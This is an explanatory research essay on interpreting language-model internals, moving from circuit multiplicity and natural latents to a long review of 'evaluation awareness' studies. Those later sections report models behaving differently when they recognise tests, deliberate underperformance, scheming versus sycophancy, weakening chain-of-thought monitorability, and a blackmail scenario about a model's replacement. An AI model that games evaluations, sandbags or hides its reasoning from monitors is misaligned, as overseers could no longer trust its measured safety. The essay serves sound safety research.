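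Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. The circuits found with rare tokens contained different connections from those found with common tokens. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. They attribute the differences to the search procedure, which selects among connections that can substitute for one another.

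That explanation doesn't cover every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits therefore have to test whether one can perform the other's function before calling them competing accounts.

### Allowing only simple maps

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only linear maps, but they need a reason for this restriction besides its convenience. One reason is that attention heads and perceptron blocks begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, so they can pick up linearly encoded information in a single step. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept this as a plausible rule of thumb. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model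 encodes one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do so.

A stronger reason comes from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three yes-or-no facts, p, q and r. The right answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". They trained one network to compute the answer the first way and another the second way, then tested both for both algorithms. With linear maps on the second layer, each network scored about 100% for its own algorithm. For the other algorithm, the first network scored about 75% and the second about 65%. A network that ignored the swaps would score about 50%. With non-linear maps, both networks scored nearly 100% for both algorithms.

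Here linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the alternatives, but more flexible maps did not. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to choose the right name after about 3,000 training steps. The linear score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start.

Requiring the maps to be linear rules out the lookup table, but more than one account can still pass. Both partial sums in the adding network passed under linear maps, and Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms passed under maps that only group neurons and divide up their activations. In the name task, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

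### Testing the account on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept a loose definition, on which a network does implement every algorithm the theorem covers, but they argue that not every such claim explains much. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested situations.

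Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Suppose the child succeeds with shapes and faces. If the child does this by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, that account was wrong or too broad. A map that only lists the answers for shapes and faces would give no prediction for arrows.

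Sutter and colleagues' results show how much the choice of new inputs matters. Their first test of the name task used sentences that the map hadn't seen, but with familiar names, and models with random weights passed it. When the names were new as well, the non-linear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights but still scored 100% on the trained version, where the linear map also did reasonably well. A map can carry over to new names in the trained model because that model processes them much as it processes familiar ones, a regularity that the model with random weights lacks.

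Some evidence also suggests that an account that passes such tests helps predict a model's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on models that judge whether a price lies between two others. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of the task, such as prices in another currency. Other methods of prediction can fail on these versions.

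Testing on new inputs is a good way to expose maps that have memorised their training examples, but it can't separate two accounts that both generalise. In the adding network, both partial sums pass the test for any three numbers, so no further input or swap of this kind would rule out either one.

### Accepting several accounts

Perhaps nobody needs to eliminate the competing accounts. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it supports prediction and control, even if it isn't the only one. They point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

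This seems right for forecasting an unaltered model. All 85 circuits in the small network give the same answers, so a forecaster can use any of them. But accounts that give the same predictions on ordinary inputs, such as those with P alone and Q alone, can give wrong predictions when somebody intervenes on the model. Geiger and colleagues add that people often want to know how a system will behave after further training, and two accounts that give the same predictions for the present system may give different ones for the retrained system.

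Accepting several accounts also makes it harder to show that a quantity is needed. If one adequate account of the adding network contains the sum of the first two numbers and another doesn't, we can't conclude from the evidence that explaining the network requires that sum. A quantity is needed in this sense only if every adequate account contains it or lets us calculate it.

### When every good account must determine a quantity

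Rival accounts don't always use the same quantities. In the earlier example, one psychologist reported a habit strength of 21.6, and another split it into two factors, 40 and 0.54. They predicted the same response, but nobody could recover the 40 from the 21.6 alone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such recovery is guaranteed.

They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden quantity of their own. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's quantity determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Two conditions guarantee this:

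- **Mediation:** once we know the hidden quantity, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Both Alice's quantity and Bob's must meet this condition.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Alice's quantity from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring any moderately large region gives nearly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no further help in predicting the motion in a distant one.

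The proof starts from the fact that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's quantity, so it is information they share. Bob's quantity accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. No weaker condition on Alice's quantity would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden quantity, because X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's quantity. He could equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too.

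To meet these conditions exactly, some value we can calculate from X₁ must always equal one we can calculate from X₂, and the two observations must be independent once that value is known. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

The approximate version of the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. If Bob's quantity meets the mediation condition exactly, and either observation alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's quantity, then Bob's quantity leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, so it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty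 about that majority, out of a possible 1 bit.

The guarantee can be almost useless when the observations are noisy. Suppose a model treats a dose as either safe or dangerous, with equal probability, and each of its answers matches this verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. If X₁ and X₂ are single answers, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's quantity leaves at most 0.94 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If X₁ and X₂ are each groups of 11 answers, each group leaves less than 0.004 bits, and the limit drops below 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way.

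Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief, z, is a candidate for a natural latent. They assume that a model's sixteen answers are independent given z, which is the mediation condition. The redundancy condition requires that the three likelihood answers alone determine z, and that the thirteen decisions alone do too. For strong models, each group of answers predicts the other well but far from perfectly, so z probably meets this condition only roughly.

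Even a perfect natural latent may be hard to find inside a network. The theorem guarantees that some function computes Alice's quantity from Bob's, but that function may be as complex as the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof. If a network's activations differ for every input, they determine every property of the input, natural or not. Wentworth and Lorell have an unproven intuition that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent contains only the information needed to link the observations. Researchers would still have to show by experiment that a particular network encodes the quantity in a form its later layers use.

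## Whether the quantity is one thing and rightly named: awareness of being evaluated

The tests so far mostly do not check whether a quantity is rightly named. "Danger" and "more than 4 grams" were rival names for the output of P, and a question about a small child could distinguish between them. Many names, including "evaluation awareness", are much vaguer. Researchers worry about evaluation awareness because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. But anyone who claims that good behaviour depends on evaluation awareness assumes that the usual measurements all capture one quantity, and that "evaluation awareness" describes it.

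### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence, because they have no agreed standard to check their tests against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

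In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the idea that they measure ambition. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it behaves as its name implies. It should agree with other measurements of the same thing, differ from measurements of other things, and predict what the named quantity should affect.

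Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't.

When a prediction fails, the measurement or the laws may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the laws poorly. Researchers who blame the laws may split the construct, for example into several types of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl then require them to test the new version on fresh data, since it may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample.

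On the usual account of evaluation awareness, a model that recognises a test will say so when asked, will often mention it in its written reasoning, and will have activations that differ from those in ordinary use. The account also predicts that more awareness makes the model behave better, but this doesn't follow from recognition alone. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, point out that a model which detects a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because the harm doesn't seem real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between a model's capability to tell tests from ordinary use and its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on that.

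### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to do something harmless, writing type hints, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a function handles. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it behaves this way and that a certain cue always means a test, then reinforced the habit with further training.

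The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests. Steering made it act as if it were in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. The researchers had computed the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so the vector can't just encode the new habit. The original model must already have represented something about testing that the new behaviour came to depend on. But the researchers deliberately trained in the link between recognising a test and behaving differently, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise without such training.

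In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes Anthropic's results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that nobody had trained for such an experiment. When Anthropic's researchers steered against a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and was much less likely to mention that it was being tested. The usual account predicts this, but the feature's label suggests a suspicion that something is fake, which a model could have outside any test.

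Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom studied the open model Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests about national security and public safety. They sampled new continuations of the model's reasoning from just before and just after the sentence where it mentioned a test, so the starting texts differed only by that sentence. They found that the sentence caused the change in compliance, and concluded that such mentions make models look safer than they are.

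### Adding and removing the thought

A broader experiment from May 2026 found much smaller effects. Researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, on 500 items from each of four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, scenarios in which misbehaviour would help the model reach a goal, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They took written reasoning that didn't mention a test, inserted a sentence that did, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to tests.

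When the sentence came about a third of the way through the reasoning, it had almost no effect on any benchmark, with effect sizes of at most 0.06 (0.1 is conventionally called small). The researchers also cut off the reasoning just before it first mentioned a test and resampled the rest until the model finished without mentioning one. This changed the answers slightly more, with effect sizes of up to 0.12. Responses that spontaneously mentioned a test differed from the others by at most 3.7 percentage points.

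Placing the sentence at the very beginning had a larger effect. It raised the share of non-committal answers to political questions by 11.3 points. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, which would explain why a late sentence does so little. The result shows that the thought of being tested can change answers if it comes early enough.

Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. On political questions, GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that shifted became more non-committal. These movements partly cancelled out. Most of the effect on harmful requests came from one model, Qwen3-32B. The models also gave few harmful answers to begin with, which left little room for awareness to improve their behaviour.

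A more basic limitation is that these experiments change what the model writes, which may differ from what it recognises. If a model has already recognised the test without saying so, inserting a sentence may add no new information, and deleting one may leave the recognition in place. A simpler version of Hua and colleagues' model shows that this can happen. It wrote type hints in about 70% of tests and 12% of ordinary tasks, and responses that mentioned the test accounted for nearly all of the difference. When a researcher resampled those responses until they no longer mentioned a test, about half still contained type hints.

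Montoya, Haskins and Adams ran a similar experiment on two models in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. After they removed every mention of evaluation they could detect, the difference in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in the other. So even if deleting these sentences doesn't change a model's behaviour, that can't show that recognising an evaluation has no effect.

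Editing activations avoids this problem. In a small study of Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher computed a direction from questions that had the same format but were framed either as a test or as ordinary use. The direction separated the two framings with an AUROC of about 0.81, even when the wording was new. The researcher then told the model to underperform and steered it along the direction to see whether this changed how much ability it withheld. Steering from one extreme to the other changed accuracy by 1.8 points, no more than random directions could produce.

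The direction was also barely better than chance at predicting which questions the model would deliberately get wrong (AUROC 0.54). But two methods of deciding which wrong answers were deliberate agreed on only 82 of 153 questions, so the labels it was tested against may have been unreliable. The steering was also weak enough that it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts. And the model underperformed because it was instructed to, so it did not need to recognise a test. The result separates test framing from withheld ability in this set-up, but it provides little evidence about a model that decides for itself to do badly when tested.

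### Testing ability and testing boundaries

Even explicit mentions of a test can mean different things. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted such mentions in Qwen3-32B's reasoning by what the model thought the user was testing. This was sometimes its ability, such as whether it could follow complex instructions, and sometimes its boundaries, such as whether it would refuse. The researchers sampled 500 responses to each of the 55 FORTRESS prompts that most often led the model to mention a test.

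| What the reasoning mentions | Responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of boundaries | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

When Zhuang and Aranguri gave each prompt equal weight, the model complied 57.3% of the time when it mentioned a test of ability and 25.2% when it mentioned a test of boundaries, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 46 points when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and 24 when they steered it away.

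These differences are large, but they improve a forecast of refusals only a little. A forecaster who sees none of the text and always predicts compliance would be right about 56% of the time on the responses in the table. Knowing whether the reasoning mentions a test raises this to 64%, because the forecaster can predict refusal whenever it does. Knowing the type of test as well raises it to 66%. The gains are small because most responses don't mention a test, and the type changes the best guess only for tests of ability.

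The type could matter much more for predicting what an intervention will do. Suppose 20 of 100 responses mention a test of ability, 20 mention a test of boundaries and 60 mention no test, and that these thoughts cause the differences in refusal rate shown in the table. Removing the 20 thoughts about ability would prevent 20 × (0.426 − 0.347), or about 1.6 refusals. Removing the 20 about boundaries would prevent about 9. Both interventions halve "evaluation awareness", but the second prevents nearly six times as many refusals.

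It is less clear whether the thoughts have these effects. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences of both types into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, and two of the sentences produced compliance rates 21.9 points apart. But they report in their results section that sentences about boundaries increased compliance, and in their discussion that these sentences increased refusal. The experiment is therefore evidence that the wording affects compliance, but we can't tell from it which type of sentence makes the model more cautious.

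They also tried to repeat Aranguri and Bloom's experiment by restarting the reasoning just before Qwen mentioned a test. In 66% of the new continuations, Qwen again mentioned a test of the same type. They conclude that the prompt and the earlier reasoning lead Qwen to that thought more than the sentence mentioning the test does.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found another division. They trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention that belief in words. When a system prompt reminded it of this role, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, but to 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

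The original model's reasoning helps explain the difference. On MMLU, it often remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (34.5%) and never that the user meant to evaluate it. On HarmBench, it made the first kind of remark 0.5% of the time and the second 14.0%. Across 3,176 prompts from 16 sets, the sign had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the first kind of remark and −0.09 with the second. The label was meant to cover all evaluation awareness but had mostly captured the recognition of exam-like questions.

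### Whether the measurements agree

According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Claude after their conversations had ended. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The two measures of awareness therefore moved in opposite directions. These results are compatible if a question prompts a model to consider something it hadn't considered before, or if Opus 4.6 noticed tests and didn't mention them.

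Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared six measurements across up to 37 open models. The measurements included how well a model can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, how well a probe of the model's activations can do the same, and how much the model's compliance changes when researchers reframe a harmful request. Only one of the 15 pairs of measurements was significantly correlated. The correlation between a model's success at recognising test transcripts and the probe's success was −0.11.

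The exception was a correlation of −0.79. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed, whereas we might expect the reverse if recognising tests generally led models to adapt their behaviour. The results rule out treating these measurements as interchangeable, but some may still be moderately related, because with about 35 models even a true correlation of 0.3 would often fail to reach significance.

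Correlations within a model need similar care when few responses mention a test. Heidari and colleagues found that activation readings hardly track such mentions, based on rank correlations below 0.19. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which limits how high the correlation can be. If 5% of responses mention a test, even a reading that ranks all of them above the rest has a rank correlation of only about 0.38. Comparing the observed values with 1 would therefore exaggerate the disagreement between readings and mentions. The values are still low, though, and in four of the six models the readings did no better than Heidari and colleagues' random directions.

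A measure of evaluation awareness should also be distinguishable from measures of other things, and several are not. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which both tests and ordinary requests could appear in benchmark format. One Gemma model's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, no better than guessing, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. Zhuang and Aranguri cite findings that directions for suppressing evaluation awareness overlap with directions for the user's intent, and that unrelated directions can suppress it equally well.

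Many studies contrast evaluation with deployment, meaning ordinary use by real customers. This contrast is also a problem, because a deployed model can still receive test questions. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model that it was deployed, its use of the section sign on a set of reasoning problems hardly changed, from 63.2% to 61.0%, but it fell to 0.9% when they told the model that it was not being evaluated. A direction that separates evaluation from deployment may therefore represent something other than whether a test is taking place.

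Another rival explanation is sycophancy, a tendency to give researchers what they seem to want. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models that behave differently when they think their answers are monitored. Others have explained this behaviour as scheming, in which the model hides its real aims. Baek and colleagues found that probing and steering couldn't distinguish scheming from sycophancy, because both explanations fit the activations. They criticise the common practice of attributing a striking behaviour to an appealing but hard-to-measure construct, choosing two measurable stand-ins, and treating a causal link between them as support for the explanation.

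### Which findings conflict

Many of the results that seem to disagree come from changing or measuring different things:

| What the researchers changed or compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations, in a model trained to use type hints under test | The model acts as in ordinary use |
| A sentence about a test, in Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS | The sentence changes compliance |
| A sentence about a test, in eight models on four benchmarks | Almost no effect midway, up to 11.3 points at the start |
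| Activations, in a Llama model told to underperform | No more effect than random directions |
| Thoughts about ability and thoughts about boundaries, in Qwen3-32B | Compliance differs by 24 to 46 points |

The first and fourth rows don't conflict, because one model had learned to make its behaviour depend on recognising a test and the other was following an instruction to do badly. The third and last rows don't conflict either. If different types of thought have different effects, a generic sentence about testing could have little effect on average.

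The second and third rows appear to conflict. Both experiments changed what a model wrote about being tested. The eight-model study included Kimi K2.5 and found almost no effect on harmful requests for that model. The benchmarks may explain the difference, since FORTRESS uses adversarial requests, while the models in the other study rarely gave harmful answers. Running both procedures on Kimi with both sets of prompts would show whether the benchmark or the procedure is responsible.

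Results also conflict on whether awareness of being evaluated makes models safer. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting an evaluation made it behave worse. But when Nayan and colleagues steered a Llama model towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often, and steering it towards "deployment" made them succeed less often. In another of their experiments, telling models that a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, while telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%.

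The two reactions to a test that Abdelnabi and Salem describe could explain this pattern. A model may be more careful if it thinks somebody is checking, and less careful if it thinks nothing is real. A steering direction for "evaluation" could represent either thought or both. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a result on Kimi K2.5 that fits this explanation. One direction, computed by contrasting fiction with reality, changed awareness and harmfulness together. Another reduced harm whether it raised or lowered mentions of a test, so harm can't depend only on how much awareness the model expresses.

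### Whether the choice of variable is arbitrary

A sceptic may object that no experiment could settle what evaluation awareness is, because researchers choose their variables before they collect data, and causal methods can estimate a variable's effect but can't define the variable. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point about whether obesity causes death. The question has no single answer until somebody specifies how people's weight would change, because dieting, surgery and illness may have different effects. Likewise, researchers can raise evaluation awareness by telling a model about a test, inserting a sentence in its reasoning or steering its activations, and each method addresses a different causal question.

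The objection is right that somebody has to choose. Cronbach and Meehl accept that several constructs may be equally defensible for a time. But once researchers have defined a variable, they can't choose what it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with temperature, which began as a judgement of how hot things feel. People then chose to measure it by the expansion of mercury, and found that samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading. That regularity gave them a reason to trust the thermometer over their sense of touch.

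Defenders of the objection recommend that researchers publish their definitions and check samples by hand, and Zhuang and Aranguri did both. Their automatic grader's decisions about ability and boundaries agreed closely with a human's, at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that other people can apply the categories, but not that they are the best ones for predicting behaviour.

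By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, the split between ability and boundaries still has to predict compliance on prompts and models that weren't used to find it. Zhuang and Aranguri's gap in compliance comes from one model and 55 prompts selected because they often produced thoughts about testing. If the split predicts compliance on new cases better than a single measure of awareness does, researchers will have a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on who drew the distinction.

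## What can be tested when only part of the inside is visible

Zhuang and Aranguri could read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and steer its activations because anyone can download its weights. The companies behind the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, so an outside investigator may see only answers. The five claims about need require different levels of access:

| Access | Information is encoded | Reading improves forecasts | Quantity influences behaviour | Quantity is necessary | No rival fits equally well |
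|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Yes | Only if inferred from answers | Only through the prompt | No | Excludes rivals that predict other answers |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Same, with fewer samples | Same, with fewer samples | No | Also excludes rivals that predict other probabilities |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes, for thoughts in the text | By editing the text | Only for the written thought | Also excludes rivals that predict other reasoning |
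| Some activations | Yes | Yes, for those activations | If the investigator can change them | Only for components in view | Excludes rivals that differ in those components |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Excludes every rival that an experiment can exclude |

An investigator who sees only answers can still change the prompt. But a new prompt changes many activations at once, so the experiment shows the effect of the prompt, not of any one quantity inside the model. Access to token probabilities mainly reduces the number of runs needed. If a change of wording raises the chance of a warning from 2% to 10%, detecting the difference with any confidence takes about 100 answers to each version. If the first token determines whether a warning follows, the investigator can read the difference from that token's probability in one run of each version.

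Asking a model about its internal state also tests only its answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that conversation alone can't distinguish a real report of an internal state from an invented one. Lindsey therefore added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Someone who can only talk to a model can't repeat this test, because it requires changing the model's activations.

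A model's written reasoning is more informative than its answers, and investigators can sometimes edit it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

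### A noisy reading of the right quantity

Even an investigator who can read activations rarely measures a quantity perfectly. Suppose a hidden state Z is 1 in half of a model's runs and 0 in the rest, and a behaviour B always equals Z. For example, Z could be whether the model has recognised a test, and B whether it refuses. A probe's reading, R, matches Z 80% of the time, and so does a cue in the text, T, such as exam-like formatting. Given Z, the errors of R and T are independent.

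In 1,000 runs, R is 1 in 500, and B is 1 in 400 of those. R and T are both 1 in 340 runs, and B is 1 in 320 of those. So

P(B = 1 | R = 1) = 400/500 = 0.80

P(B = 1 | R = 1, T = 1) = 320/340 ≈ 0.94

If R is 1 and T is 0, the probability is only 0.50. Z determines B completely, so the cue T would add nothing to the prediction if the investigator knew Z. The investigator knows only the probe's reading R, and T improves the prediction only because it corrects some of the probe's errors. The large difference T makes when R is known therefore doesn't show that Z explains only part of the behaviour.

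This gain would not show up in accuracy. A forecaster is right 80% of the time with either R alone or both measurements, because the two disagree in 320 of the 1,000 runs and the forecaster can then only guess. But using both reduces the remaining uncertainty about B from 0.72 to 0.54 bits.

So if adding text improves on a probe's predictions, this is weak evidence that the hypothesised quantity leaves something out. An investigator who knows the probe's error rate can calculate how much improvement to expect from noise alone. In this example, noise alone would give a probability of 0.94, while 0.99 would suggest that T has some further connection with B. A better probe also helps, because it leaves less noise for T to correct. If R matched Z 99% of the time and noise were the only source of improvement, T would raise the probability only from 0.99 to 0.997. If T's contribution stayed large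 as the probe improved, that would be evidence of a second influence.

Both checks assume that the probe's errors are independent of T's. If the probe had learned to detect exam-like formatting, it would share T's errors, and adding T might then not improve the prediction even though the probe was poor.

### Effects that seem to bypass a quantity

Noise can also distort causal estimates. Suppose the investigator adds exam-like formatting to a random half of the prompts. The formatting raises the share of runs in which the model recognises a test from 20% to 80%, and refusals rise with it. The whole 60-point effect passes through Z, so Z is a mediator.

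The investigator estimates the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through Z, by comparing runs with the same reading R. When R is 1, the model refuses 94% of the time with the formatting and 50% without it. When R is 0, it refuses 50% of the time with the formatting and 6% without it. Both gaps are 44 points, so nearly three-quarters of the effect appears to bypass Z, although none of it does, because runs with the same R can still differ in Z.

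An unmeasured mediator causes a similar mistake. In the painkiller model, an investigator who can see only P and holds it at 0 will find that the dose still determines the warnings. This looks like a direct effect, but it passes through Q. In practice, calling an effect "direct" means only that it doesn't pass through anything the investigator held fixed.

An unmeasured common cause can even make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested whenever a prompt has exam-like formatting or makes a dangerous request, but refuses exactly when the request is dangerous, so the formatting has no effect on refusals. Half of the prompts have the formatting, half are dangerous, and the two are independent. An investigator who hasn't recorded which requests are dangerous compares only the runs in which the model suspects a test. In the runs without the formatting,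 only a dangerous request could have raised the suspicion, so the model always refuses. In the runs with it, the model refuses half the time, so the formatting seems to reduce refusals by 50 percentage points.

The investigator can prevent this error by steering the model to suspect a test in every run. The model then refuses half of the prompts with the formatting and half of those without it. But steering requires permission to change activations and a direction that captures the whole suspicion. Assigning the formatting at random doesn't prevent the error, because the investigator still selects runs by the model's suspicion, which both the formatting and the danger affect.

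### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Probes look for quantities that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders can suggest new ones, because they learn a set of directions without labelled examples. They rewrite an activation h as

h = b + Dz + e

Here b is a fixed vector, z is a list of feature values, most of which are zero, D contains a direction for each feature, and e is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. Training favours a small e and few active features. Researchers then name each feature by examining the text that activates it.

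Even a small e can contain the hypothesised quantity. Suppose h is (5, 1, 2), b is zero and the features add up to (5, 1, 0), so e is (0, 0, 2). The squared entries of h add up to 30 and those of e to 4, so by this measure the features account for about 87% of the activation. But if the quantity is stored in the third number, the features capture none of it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent. Training can split a concept among several features, or let a specific feature absorb a general one. For example, a "painkiller" feature might stay at zero on questions about paracetamol because a "paracetamol" feature already encodes that the drug is a painkiller.

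Recovery also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In an experiment with artificial data made from 128 known directions, one kind of autoencoder had a recovery rate of 98.4% when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers can't choose the setting by measuring recovery. When researchers have labels for a quantity, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the features with a probe trained on the original activations, which still contain e.

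### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages and outputs a vector, which should be as close as possible to the original activation. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

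1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, telling it to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. After this training, scores were typically 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the scores to 0.6–0.8 but left a fifth to two-fifths of the variance unexplained. Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.

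### Test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer who was going to replace it, without ever mentioning in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. The verbaliser's descriptions still included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

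To measure awareness systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted the model as aware if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. In real conversations the rate was below 1%.

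A response is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so rare mistakes add up. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The low rate in real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than this on ordinary text, though they could be more common on text that resembles a test. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the measure detected awareness, apparently because the measure samples only 50 of a response's several thousand tokens. If signs of awareness appeared at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time.

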